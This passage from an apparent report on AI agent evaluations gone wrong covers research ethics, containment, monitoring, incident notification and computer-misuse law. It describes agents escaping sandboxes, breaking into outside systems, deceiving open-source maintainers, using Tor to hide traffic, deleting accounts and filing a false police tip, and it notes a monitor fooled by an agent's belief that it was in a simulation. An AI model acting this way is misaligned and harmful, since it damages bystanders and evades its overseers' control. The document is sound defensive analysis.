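A bystander who rents machines from the same provider is only slightly better off. That bystander has a contract with AWS but none with the customer whose agent caused the damage, and any claim against AWS is subject to the cap.

There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. A provider cannot know the purpose of every program its customers run, and if it had to cover the harm those programs did to anyone on the internet, it would charge far more or monitor customers much more closely. The operator chose the task and the network access, so it is reasonable for the operator to bear the cost. However, the provider is often the only party able to stop an agent when its operator is asleep or has not noticed the problem, and it has made no commitment to the people at risk.

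Because bystanders have no contract, they never agreed to the liability cap, the exclusion of lost profits or AWS's requirement that many customers take disputes to private arbitration. Those terms therefore do not limit any claim the general law gives them against the operator or the provider.

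## Research-ethics rules for experiments that touch other people's systems

A cloud contract gives bystanders almost no rights because it covers only the provider and the customer. Research ethics is concerned first with the people an experiment may affect, whether or not they have agreed to anything. Network researchers have had to think about strangers for decades, because surveying the internet requires sending traffic to other people's machines. Their main rules predate today's AI agents and don't bind many of the people who now run those agents, but they set out in detail what an experimenter owes to strangers before starting.

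### From courtesy to conference rules

In 1991 the Internet Activities Board, which guided the Internet's technical development, published seven conditions for research studies in *Guidelines for Internet Measurement Activities* (RFC 1262; Cerf, 1991). Researchers should respect privacy, security and acceptable-use policies, and should not publish statistics that identify individual users or institutions. They should avoid overloading networks, contact the service providers if a study will affect operations, and make their plans easy to find. If administrators might mistake the study for an attack, researchers should warn CERT, the emergency response team of the time. If a study would place an undue burden on somebody's machine or network, they need explicit permission first.

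Cerf also ruled out collecting data by breaking into systems. The board could not enforce any of this and appealed to courtesy, which was more realistic when a researcher could announce a study on a few mailing lists. An accidental scan by an agent fails several of the conditions, because the operator cannot warn anyone about a scan they don't know will happen, or publish a plan for it.

The US Department of Homeland Security later funded a working group to write fuller principles. The resulting *Menlo Report* (2012) adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis of American rules on medical and behavioural research, to research on computers and networks. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, on law and the public interest.

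| Principle | General duty | Duty to people who cannot be asked |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide, with full information, whether to take part | Respect those who are affected without being the target; ask an ethics board to waive consent; inform them afterwards where possible |
| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh the risks against the benefits | Include their risks in the weighing, and plan how to limit any harm that occurs |
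| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Do not choose them because they are convenient |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the relevant laws and contracts, and be open and accountable | Be especially open where the people affected are hard to identify |

The waiver of consent is the most important of these provisions for bystanders. *The Menlo Report* gives the example of researchers studying a botnet, a network of machines that criminals have taken over. The researchers could not inform the owners of hundreds of thousands of infected home computers. But impracticality is only one of the four conditions for a waiver in the US rules that the report describes. The research must also involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers must give subjects further information afterwards when appropriate. A waiver does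 not change the law, so researchers may still need the owner's authorisation to access a computer.

EPIC (2012), an American privacy group, objected that the principles were non-binding and unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow federal privacy laws instead. The criticism was fair, since the working group had deliberately recommended no means of enforcement. Self-regulation also has to compete with the pressure to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) acknowledge in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, a companion to the report, that these pressures can conflict with ethical care.

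Conferences can put some pressure on researchers to address ethics, because they decide which papers to publish. ACM IMC, a leading conference on internet measurement, requires an ethics statement in every 2026 paper, though a single sentence is enough if the work raises no ethical issues. An ethics board must approve studies of human subjects, or find them exempt, before they begin. Reviewers may also raise ethical concerns about any other study.

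In 2026 the USENIX Security Symposium, a major computer security conference, went further by requiring an appendix in which authors normally had to identify everyone the research might affect, including companies, and explain which harms they had and had not prevented. Authors also had to justify both doing the research and publishing it, as separate decisions. Researchers experimenting on live systems without consent had to take particular care. They had to consider the provider's costs, its staff's time and the effect on ordinary users, and look for safer methods even if those were harder. They could not defend a method solely by pointing to an earlier study that had used it.

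For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and may still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established methods to need little analysis and wants to concentrate on new or substantial risks. This is reasonable for routine work, but it leaves authors to judge whether their work is routine.

Conferences review the ethics of an experiment only after it is over, and only if somebody submits a paper about it. They don't review tests that a company reports only in a blog post or that a hobbyist never reports.

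### Good practice for scanning

The Michigan team published practical recommendations with ZMap in 2013, and at least 53 later papers refer to these recommendations. In their 2024 review, Durumeric and colleagues reduced the recommendations to six practices.

Researchers who plan to scan other people's networks should first check whether somebody has already published the data. If they do scan, they should send no more probes than the research needs, at the lowest workable rate. They should identify the scanner through the public records attached to its address and through a website that explains the scans. Network owners need a simple way to ask for exclusion, and a list of the scanner's addresses so that they can block the scans themselves. Researchers should test new code on their own systems and then on a small scale, and tell their local IT staff, who will receive the complaints. Researchers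 who discover security problems should report them and consider warning the owners.

Durumeric and colleagues warn against treating this list as proof that a study was ethical. They also allow exceptions. For example, a team tracking a particular criminal group might have good reason to hide its identity, or to keep scanning a network that has asked to be excluded.

For a planned scan, an agent's operator can adopt most of these practices, such as giving the agent a labelled address, an exclusion list and a speed limit. For an unplanned scan, measures already in place on the network are the most useful, because a website explaining the agent's purpose will be wrong if the agent has started doing something else.

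### Why ethics boards decline such work

American ethics boards mainly review research on "human subjects". The definition quoted in *The Menlo Report* covers living individuals about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. A scan usually collects facts about machines, so a board can correctly decide that a scanning study is outside its remit, even if the study could shut down a factory.

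When an ethics board decides that it doesn't need to judge a study, it has not approved the study, though researchers sometimes present the decision as approval. USENIX tells authors that even approval is not enough, because boards are not expected to understand computer security research well.

The definition of human-subjects research is arguably broader than review boards assume. According to *The Menlo Report*, "intervention" includes manipulating a person's environment for research, which could cover that person's computer or the automated appliances in their home. The report's working group wanted reviewers to ask whether research could harm people, not just whether it involved human subjects. That test would cover an agent that might disturb a medical device or an industrial controller. It would also make boards review a lot of harmless research, and they already lack the expertise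 to assess the technical risks of the studies they see.

Some agent runs would meet even the narrow definition. When Claude Opus 4.7 collected chat histories and the email addresses of a real application's users, it arguably obtained identifiable private information. Nobody had planned this collection, so an ethics board reviewing the plan would have seen only a test against a fictional company.

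Many agent experiments never go before an ethics board. Federal rules require review for federally funded research, but they normally don't cover a company testing its own model with its own money. ACM IMC expects authors without access to a board to follow an ethical protocol and explain how it meets the principles, which is a sensible standard for companies too.

### The Carna botnet

In 2012 an anonymous researcher used other people's devices to survey the internet. *Internet Census 2012*, the researcher's own report, explains that many small devices, often running Linux, accepted logins with a default password or no password. The researcher installed a scanning program on several hundred thousand of them, named the network the Carna botnet, and published all the data.

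Mark Schloesser of the security company Rapid7 told SecurityWeek that collecting data this way was "highly illegal in most countries". The owners had not agreed to lend their devices, and a weak password is not permission. The researcher had already written in the published account that "No devices were harmed during this experiment", and had reported shutting the botnet down afterwards. The researcher also hoped that the data would help others and raise awareness of insecure devices, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Internet Census 2012*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Carna botnet* quotes a more personal motive, the chance to "have fun with computers and the internet" on a scale few people ever would.

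Even if no device was harmed, as the researcher claimed, the researcher used the owners' electricity and internet connections and made scans of strangers' systems appear to come from the owners' addresses. The researcher also could not have known that no device was harmed, because owners who noticed a fault had no reason to connect it with a survey they had never heard of.

The Carna survey was also less necessary than it seemed. A year later, ZMap could scan one port across the public internet from a single server. Scanning the hundreds of ports that Carna covered would have taken one server much longer, but a slower survey was possible without using hundreds of thousands of strangers' devices.

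A further dispute was whether researchers should use the data. In *Carna botnet scans confirmed* (2013), CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet, verified that the scans had taken place and noted that the ethics of using the data were even more complex than the question of its scientific reliability. Refusing to use the data would not undo the intrusions, but using it freely could encourage others to break into systems and collect data that respectable researchers may not collect themselves. The same question arises when an AI agent's transcript contains useful facts about systems the agent should never have entered.

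### Encore

In a 2015 paper, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster described Encore, a tool for detecting internet censorship. Website owners added a short piece of code to their pages. The code made each visitor's browser request a file from another site that might be blocked in the visitor's country, then reported whether the file had arrived. The researchers collected measurements from about 88,000 IP addresses in 170 countries, mostly without the visitors' knowledge.

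The objection was that a visitor could be punished for the request. A government that monitors browsing would see a person's connection trying to reach a banned site, but not that a researcher's code had caused it. The people at greatest risk lived under the most repressive governments, and the researchers had no way to learn whether anyone had suffered.

Burnett and Feamster replied that web pages constantly make browsers fetch material from other companies without asking the user, for example to display a social network's buttons. They had started with a longer list of sites, then limited the tests to small icons that many pages already load from a few very popular sites. Asking for consent would have meant explaining a technical system to people in many languages. It might also have increased the danger, because people who had knowingly agreed to test censorship could no longer deny it.

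The argument from ordinary browsing is fairly persuasive for the short list but does not justify the longer one. The deniability argument weakens the researchers' case, because deniability matters only if participation could get somebody into trouble, and it is then hard to claim that the risk is minimal.

Ethics boards at two universities did not treat the project as human-subjects research. The SIGCOMM networking conference accepted the paper, but its programme committee added a statement above it declining to endorse the experiments. The committee wanted future guidelines to forbid exposing users to an appreciable risk of substantial harm without informed consent.

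People who share a connection with an AI agent may have to explain traffic they did not send, as might visitors to websites that ran Encore.

### The flawed Linux patches

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers who review changes to Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, would notice if a change introduced security flaws. Under invented names, they proposed small changes that appeared to fix minor bugs but also introduced such flaws.

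The maintainers objected that they had been experimented on without their consent and had spent time on proposals made in bad faith. In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the same research group, a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing. Developers then rechecked hundreds of its earlier contributions and found most of them sound. The experiment therefore took up far more time than reading a few short patches, and it cast suspicion on uninvolved people at the university.

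Wu and Lu replied that they had kept the patches very short, warned the maintainers before anyone could merge a flawed one, and supplied correct fixes for the real bugs. They said they were studying the review process, not the people in it, and the university's board had accepted that the work was not human research. They also argued that asking permission would have alerted the reviewers and spoiled the test. They later apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

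The distinction between studying a process and studying people fails here, because the process consisted of people reading messages and deciding whether to trust them. The argument against asking permission is stronger, but the project's leaders could have agreed to a test at an unannounced time without telling each reviewer, much as a company agrees to test its staff with fake phishing emails. If they had refused, the researchers would have had to find another method or give up the study. USENIX now reminds authors that not doing the research is sometimes the most ethical choice.

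Wu and Lu at least chose the deception and could limit it. In AISI's test, nobody planned for the agent to lie to two open-source maintainers, and nobody was ready to tell them the truth before they made a decision.

### Reviewing one planned agent run

Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often a new open-weight model can break into a practice server. The student plans 200 overnight runs on a cloud account the university pays for, and wants to give the agent open internet access so it can download tools. This design resembles AISI's.

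#### Who could be affected?

*The Menlo Report* puts the question of who could be affected before all others. A student planning an experiment should list the cloud company, customers at nearby network addresses, the sites that supply the tools, the owners of any system that resembles the target, and people whose data are on those systems. The list should also include other users of the university's cloud account, who could lose their machines if the provider suspends it.

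*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) can help researchers identify possible harms. Research can expose sensitive information, disrupt services, violate legal or ethical norms, or give attackers useful methods. USENIX also expects teams to consider the risks to their own members and to make sure that the most junior people can refuse. This matters if a supervisor suggests running the agent from a student's home to save money.

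#### Who can consent?

A university can agree to the use of its cloud account, and its cloud provider may already permit tests on a customer's own machines, but neither can consent for people on other networks. *The Menlo Report* allows a provider to act for its own users in some low-risk studies, but an agent with open internet access can also affect people who are not that provider's users.

The student could ask the ethics board to waive the consent requirement. A single harmless probe to a public address might count as minimal risk, but entering a stranger's system would not. The fact that break-ins happen in ordinary life does not justify a researcher causing another. The board should refuse the request because the student cannot promise that contact will stop at a probe.

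#### Do the benefits justify the risk?

The answer depends heavily on how often the student expects the agent to leave the exercise. At Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, 200 runs have at most about a 2% chance of producing one. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, the student should expect such actions in about 16 of the 200 runs.

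AISI's figure is the better guide because its set-up was closer to the student's. But most of the actions came from one of the seven models, so the student's model may be safer or less safe than the figure suggests. *The Menlo Report* makes the researcher responsible for identifying plausible risks, so the student should not choose the lower figure merely because it makes the study easier to approve.

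A safer design would probably answer the same question. The student could download the tools in advance and let the agent reach only those files and the practice server. The result might understate what a real attacker could do with the whole internet available, which is why AISI allowed access. But the student wants to know whether the model can break into one server, and a slightly less realistic test is worth accepting if it avoids putting strangers at risk.

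#### Who bears the burden?

The student gains a thesis chapter, and model developers and defenders may gain useful knowledge, but an affected bystander might gain nothing. Under the principle of justice, researchers should not arbitrarily target people for convenience or because of their technical competence. The student does not intend to target anyone, but an agent that looks for a way into systems will succeed most often against owners who lack the money or skill to secure them.

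#### Which rules apply?

The student has to check the cloud contract, the university's network policy, the model's licence and the law in every place the agent might reach. Open access makes the legal check almost impossible, because the agent could contact machines in any country. Under the safer design, the legal check covers only the places where the permitted machines are.

#### What happens if something goes wrong?

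*The Menlo Report* recommends preparing for unlikely but serious outcomes, with written procedures and a list of people to notify. The student needs someone who can stop the runs at night, a contact at the cloud company, and someone assigned to write to affected bystanders. An ethics board that has approved the study may require immediate reports of serious incidents and can halt the work. If the board has declined jurisdiction, the student should name someone else who can halt it.

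Researchers should protect transcripts that identify people and destroy them after a reasonable period. But Anthropic's January incident was discovered only in September, and without the transcript nobody could have told the affected party what the agent had done. The student should therefore search the transcripts for outside contact soon after each run, before deciding which to delete.

#### Should the results be published?

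Whether to publish is a separate decision, since the transcripts may describe working attacks or strangers' systems. If the student discovers an unexpected harm, USENIX expects the team to take responsibility, document the harm and explain what it has done to repair it. USENIX explicitly considers it unethical to foresee a harm, run the experiment anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. After the 2026 incidents, a student who allowed open internet access would struggle to argue that an intrusion was unforeseen.

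The original plan should therefore not go ahead. The restricted version can, provided the student first checks that the restrictions work.

### Where the review strains

The student can list the affected parties only by category while the agent may go anywhere. The operator of a ZMap survey cannot name the owners of 3.7 billion addresses either, but knows what each owner will receive, usually one small packet, and can assess its effect in advance. The operator of an open-ended agent knows neither who will be affected nor what the agent will do to them. Ethics reviewers can handle unknown people if the action is fixed, or varied actions if the participants have agreed to them, but they have much more trouble when both the people and the actions are unknown.

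*The Menlo Report* comes closest to this problem in its example of live malicious software. A researcher studying such software may have to run it and let it communicate with the criminals who control it, and it might infect outside computers despite several layers of protection. The working group did not forbid the study but wanted reviewers to compare the risk with what computer users ordinarily experience and with the value of the knowledge. By the same reasoning, a small chance that an agent will escape a well-sealed test need not rule out the test. The example gives little support to an operator who leaves the connection open, because the layers of protection made the accident unlikely.

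An agent can also change the kind of study being done. A board may correctly decide at the start that a test involves only servers. If the agent then writes to a maintainer under a false name, the study involves deceiving a person, which researchers would normally need to justify and plan to explain afterwards. Boards could make their decisions conditional, so that contact with any outside person or system ends the run and sends the study back for review.

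A more reliable approach is to decide before the run which systems the agents may contact, and to enforce that list on the network. The operator then needs consent only from the owners of those systems, and there may be only two or three. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier of this kind, so the review should still consider whose systems the agents could reach if the barrier failed.

Some institutions began writing such conditions for agents in 2026. The University of Helsinki requires isolation for research with OpenClaw, and AISI has a new rule on internet access. Both limit what an agent can reach, so they don't depend on predicting what it will do.

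The AI section of USENIX's 2027 call for papers covers how papers are prepared. It makes authors responsible for AI-generated text, code and experimental data as if they had produced it themselves, but it does not cover the systems an agent contacted while producing the data. The general ethics rules still apply to those systems, and authors should not treat an agent with open internet access as an established method that needs little analysis.

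## Limiting, detecting and reporting contact with outsiders

The student's restricted experiment is safe only if somebody sets up the restrictions and checks them. The incidents of 2026 give a fair idea of which precautions would have protected bystanders and how much of a burden each would have been.

### Before a run

A written scope lists the systems an agent may contact and what it may do to them. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents contained one, and Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A scope takes little time to write, but it makes a test somewhat less realistic because real attackers have to find their targets. An operator can keep some of that realism by naming a range of addresses without revealing which machine is the target.

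A list of permitted actions works better than a list of banned ones. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The agent filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. An instruction to read pages and submit nothing would have ruled out submitting the police form. Anthropic could then have tested form-filling on copies of websites, although these take longer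 to set up.

A network that denies outbound access by default blocks every outside connection except those on a short list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment.

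A working block would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, the related one at OpenAI and the AISI incident. A block did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke through it. The main drawback is that somebody has to work out beforehand which tools the agent will need and copy them in, and a run may fail if they forget one.

The block also has to cover every place where agents run. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking outgoing traffic by default on its own computing clusters. It later acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

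Operators need to test the isolation before each run. Anthropic blames the open connection in its July incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Trying to reach an outside server from the test machine takes minutes and would very probably have exposed the mistake.

Anthropic now also asks its partners to run a harder test. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It might have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, though a short test can miss flaws that only appear over thousands of runs. The added delay matters because Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations involving thousands of simulations.

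The same rehearsal should confirm that the task has a solution and that the stop command works. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that in Anthropic's January incident, the exit command failed and the session continued until the model used up its text allowance.

Checking fictional names against real domains would have protected the company that agents from several developers attacked. Irregular checked once and missed the domain. It now plans to repeat the check before each run because people register new domains all the time. A search costs almost nothing, but it is safer for the evaluator to register the invented name itself, for a small yearly fee. Neither measure would have protected the site that one model also reached, because that site's name was only similar to the invented one.

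### Telling an agent that it is offline

Telling an agent in its prompt that it is offline cannot block a connection. If the claim is false, it can increase the risk to third parties, because an agent that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every real website it reaches as a replica.

Anthropic now tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the network is misconfigured, so an agent that finds an open connection has been told not to use it, rather than wrongly told that it has no access.

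An agent can still break the rule. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) rightly concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

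### Was open internet access justified?

AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model. If a closed test makes a model seem weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, which could put far more people at risk than a test with internet access would. Irregular similarly argues that without controlled internet access, some scenarios lose the realism that makes them useful.

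AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, but open access let them do much more. Open access also weakened the measurement. When an agent uses accounts left behind by an earlier agent, or spends its time deceiving a maintainer, the run is poor evidence of whether the model can break into the practice network unaided.

Limiting access to useful sites is hard. GitHub, for example, is an obvious source of tools, and it is also where the Mythos 5 agent proposed its malicious code. An operator could add a relay that lets files in and blocks everything going out, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a service with a similar purpose. For most tests, copying the tools into the test environment beforehand is safer.

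AISI's later rule, which requires a justification each time an agent is given internet access, is therefore better. It still allows a realistic test where realism matters, but somebody has to explain what the agent needs and why a copy won't do. Anthropic sets a further condition for its unreleased models. It works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

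### During and after a run

Live monitoring limits the damage when other precautions fail, provided the monitor can stop the run without waiting for permission. AISI had no monitor built for this evaluation. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on the morning of 28 July. AISI then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. A monitor able to stop the runs on the first day could have spared the maintainers most of the deception.

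Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which also left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags most of what it does. Irregular compares spotting forbidden actions to finding a needle in a "highly suspicious haystack". A monitor needs the scope of the exercise to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. An alarm on network traffic is less affected because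 it can be triggered by a forbidden destination, without any need to interpret the agent's reasons.

A network log that recorded the time, destination, port and run number of each outgoing connection could have helped Anthropic find its January incident much sooner, with fewer transcripts to read. In its first review, the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. In a later, wider review, it searched for signs such as public IP addresses, then had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. Such logs take up storage, and the operator has to protect them because they describe strangers' systems.

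A public contact for complaints lets bystanders report problems. It could have helped Hugging Face, which first had to investigate an intruder it could not identify. It might also have ended the use of DseWiki sooner, where about 18,000 messages accumulated before independent researchers worked out what was happening. Someone with the ability to stop the agent must read the complaints, including at night. A contact does not help bystanders who notice nothing, and those who do notice may be unable to trace the agent. AISI's agent, for example, used Tor to hide the origin of some of its traffic.

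A student who can't staff a monitoring desk overnight can still block outgoing traffic and run the agent only while awake.

### How long detection and notice took

| Incident | First contact | Detection | Who detected it | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | By 9 September |
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | April for the earliest | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review of transcripts | 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July |
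| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Before 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Before 29 July | By 29 July | Irregular | By 4 August |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's security team | By 4 August |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Anthropic | 7 October |

In Anthropic's July cases, nearly all the delay in notification came before detection. The company identified the incidents on a Friday and sent notices on the Monday, but the earliest intrusion had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, the affected organisations might have been notified even later.

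AISI detected its incident in three days but did not inform OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the alert. It had contacted GitHub and other affected parties by the time it published on 4 August. AISI spent some of the time after the alert reviewing all 122 runs, but it could have sent the maintainers a short warning on the first day without waiting for that review.

Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police that its AI model, Claude, had submitted a false murder tip through a website. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until then, and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) notes that the authorities criticised the delay. Their criticism was justified even though the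 tip did no apparent damage, because if the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have spent weeks investigating an invented sighting before Anthropic told them it was false.

A false tip is easy to overlook because it involves no break-in. In September, after the messages on DseWiki came to light, OpenAI wrote that AI companies had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident, and it promised a framework. A workable rule for protecting bystanders would be to report any contact that may have exposed their data, changed their records or taken up their staff's time, whether or not it counts as hacking. Statutes may require a report sooner or to other people.

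### What a useful notice contains

A bystander needs enough detail to find the agent's activity in their own logs and undo its effects. The notice should give the source addresses, the systems contacted and the start and end times with the time zone. It should also list what the agent read, copied, changed or deleted, any accounts it created, and any passwords it obtained. In the January incident, an owner who knew only that "an intrusion" had occurred might have replaced the passwords but not restored the settings the agent had changed.

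The notice should also state where copied data went, who could have seen it and whether the operator still has it. If the operator doesn't know, it should say so. Anthropic gave PyPI technical details to help it recognise the activity, and such details are more useful than an apology alone.

Full transcripts are the best evidence, but they can contain working attacks and other victims' data. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share the transcripts. Until they do, an operator can send each bystander the parts about that bystander's systems and store the rest securely for investigators.

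A message saying that an AI agent has broken into a company's systems may look like a scam, so the operator should name a contact whom the recipient can reach through the operator's official website or switchboard. The operator should send the first notice as soon as it knows whom the agent affected, especially if stolen passwords still work, and can send further details later.

Public disclosure is a separate step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Naming an organisation before it has fixed the weakness could invite another intrusion. Besides the police tip, the paper covers other cases, including some on US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency concerned.

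### Who should clean up and pay

Once investigators and the affected party have the evidence they need, the operator should remove whatever the agent left on public services, as AISI did with GitHub's help, and delete the data the agent copied. The operator should not go back into a bystander's machine to repair it unless the owner agrees, because that would be another intrusion.

The system's owner should decide how to repair it, and the operator should pay the reasonable cost of investigating the intrusion, rebuilding machines, replacing passwords and informing customers. The operator should also pay for staff time and for the time of volunteers, such as a free software maintainer who spends an evening dealing with a fraud and may have no invoice to show for it.

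The bystander's own security may have been poor. Irregular wrote that the real company in its name clash lacked several common protections. A bystander can reasonably pay to fix such weaknesses, which it would have had to fix anyway, but not for the investigation, because without the agent there would have been nothing to investigate.

When a developer, an evaluator and a contractor share the blame, one of them should pay the bystander promptly and recover the others' shares later. The operator is usually the best choice, since it started the run and holds the records. Anthropic wrote in July that it had reached two organisations and was helping them repair the damage, but it did not say who would pay.

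### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its new practices, and outside testing has resumed on those terms. These practices covered hacking tests, but the Philadelphia tip came from an ordinary browsing exercise. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

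OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree on the details of each test's set-up with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding that left the connection open.

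AISI promised tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made these changes. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the first phase was complete and that most evaluations could resume. The pause had lasted about two months, a long time for a body whose job is to find dangerous abilities before models reach the public.

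Shared guidance has developed more slowly. Irregular proposed a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described plans to work with industry to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI does not intend to impose requirements on developers.

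The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and intelligence agency, published more specific guidance on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests in which agents can run code, use tools or reach networks, or in which someone has reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to consider in advance how an agent could misuse its access, to issue passwords that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The guidance is mainly for senior leaders who authorise such tests, and it excludes agents in everyday use, so it does little for people who share a home network with someone running such an agent.

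## Unauthorised-access law and the question of intent

Laws against computer intrusion apply to everyone, unlike guidance on safe testing, which is voluntary. Legislators wrote them with a human intruder in mind, someone who chooses a target and knows they have no right to enter it. When an AI agent chooses the target, the intrusion can look just like a crime even though nobody had the state of mind the crime requires.

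### The main offences in the United States and Britain

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American hacking law. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including machines abroad if their use affects American commerce. Britain's equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. These are the offences most likely to fit an agent's intrusion:

| Offence | What the person does | Required state of mind | Required result |
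|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Enters a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond it | Intends the access | Obtains information |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, code or command | Knows they are sending it and intends damage | Damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Enters without authorisation | Intends the access and is reckless about damage | Damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Enters without authorisation | Intends the access | Damage and loss |
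| UK section 1 | Makes a computer perform a function | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised | None |
| UK section 3 | Does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends to impair a computer or its data or is reckless about doing so | None |

The U.S. Code defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Claude Opus 4.7 caused damage in this sense when it deleted a user's account. Copying a file and leaving the original intact probably isn't damage, but it can still be an offence under (a)(2), because the intruder has obtained information.

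Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Recklessness about the harm is enough for liability under the CFAA only if the person also intended the access, and under section 3 only if they also knew that the act was unauthorised.

Under section 3, the recklessness need not relate to any particular computer. Doing an act also includes causing one, so a person could commit the offence through an agent. Section 3ZA, a more serious British offence, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. As with section 3, the person must know that the act is unauthorised, but recklessness about the damage is enough.

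### Suing under the American statute

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, while the British Act creates no equivalent claim. A claimant under the CFAA must normally show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. This can include the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost while a service was down.

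A family that spends a weekend resetting its devices would rarely reach $5,000 in losses. Hugging Face, which rebuilt machines and hired forensic specialists, almost certainly would. Its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

The threshold does not apply if the intrusion injured somebody, threatened public health or safety, potentially impaired a person's medical care, or damaged certain US government computers. A hospital could therefore sue over an agent that disturbed its patient records without first adding up its costs. Under the statute, only the government can combine losses from a related course of conduct across many computers. If an agent costs a hundred small firms $600 each, a prosecutor can count $60,000, even though each firm's own loss is far below the threshold.

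Claimants under the CFAA have two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage, which helps bystanders who learn of an intrusion months later. They cannot sue under the CFAA for negligent software design, so a bystander cannot use it to complain that a developer trained its model badly. They must also prove an actual violation, including the required intent.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program on 2 November 1988. He meant only to gauge the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, but the program brought thousands of computers to a halt.

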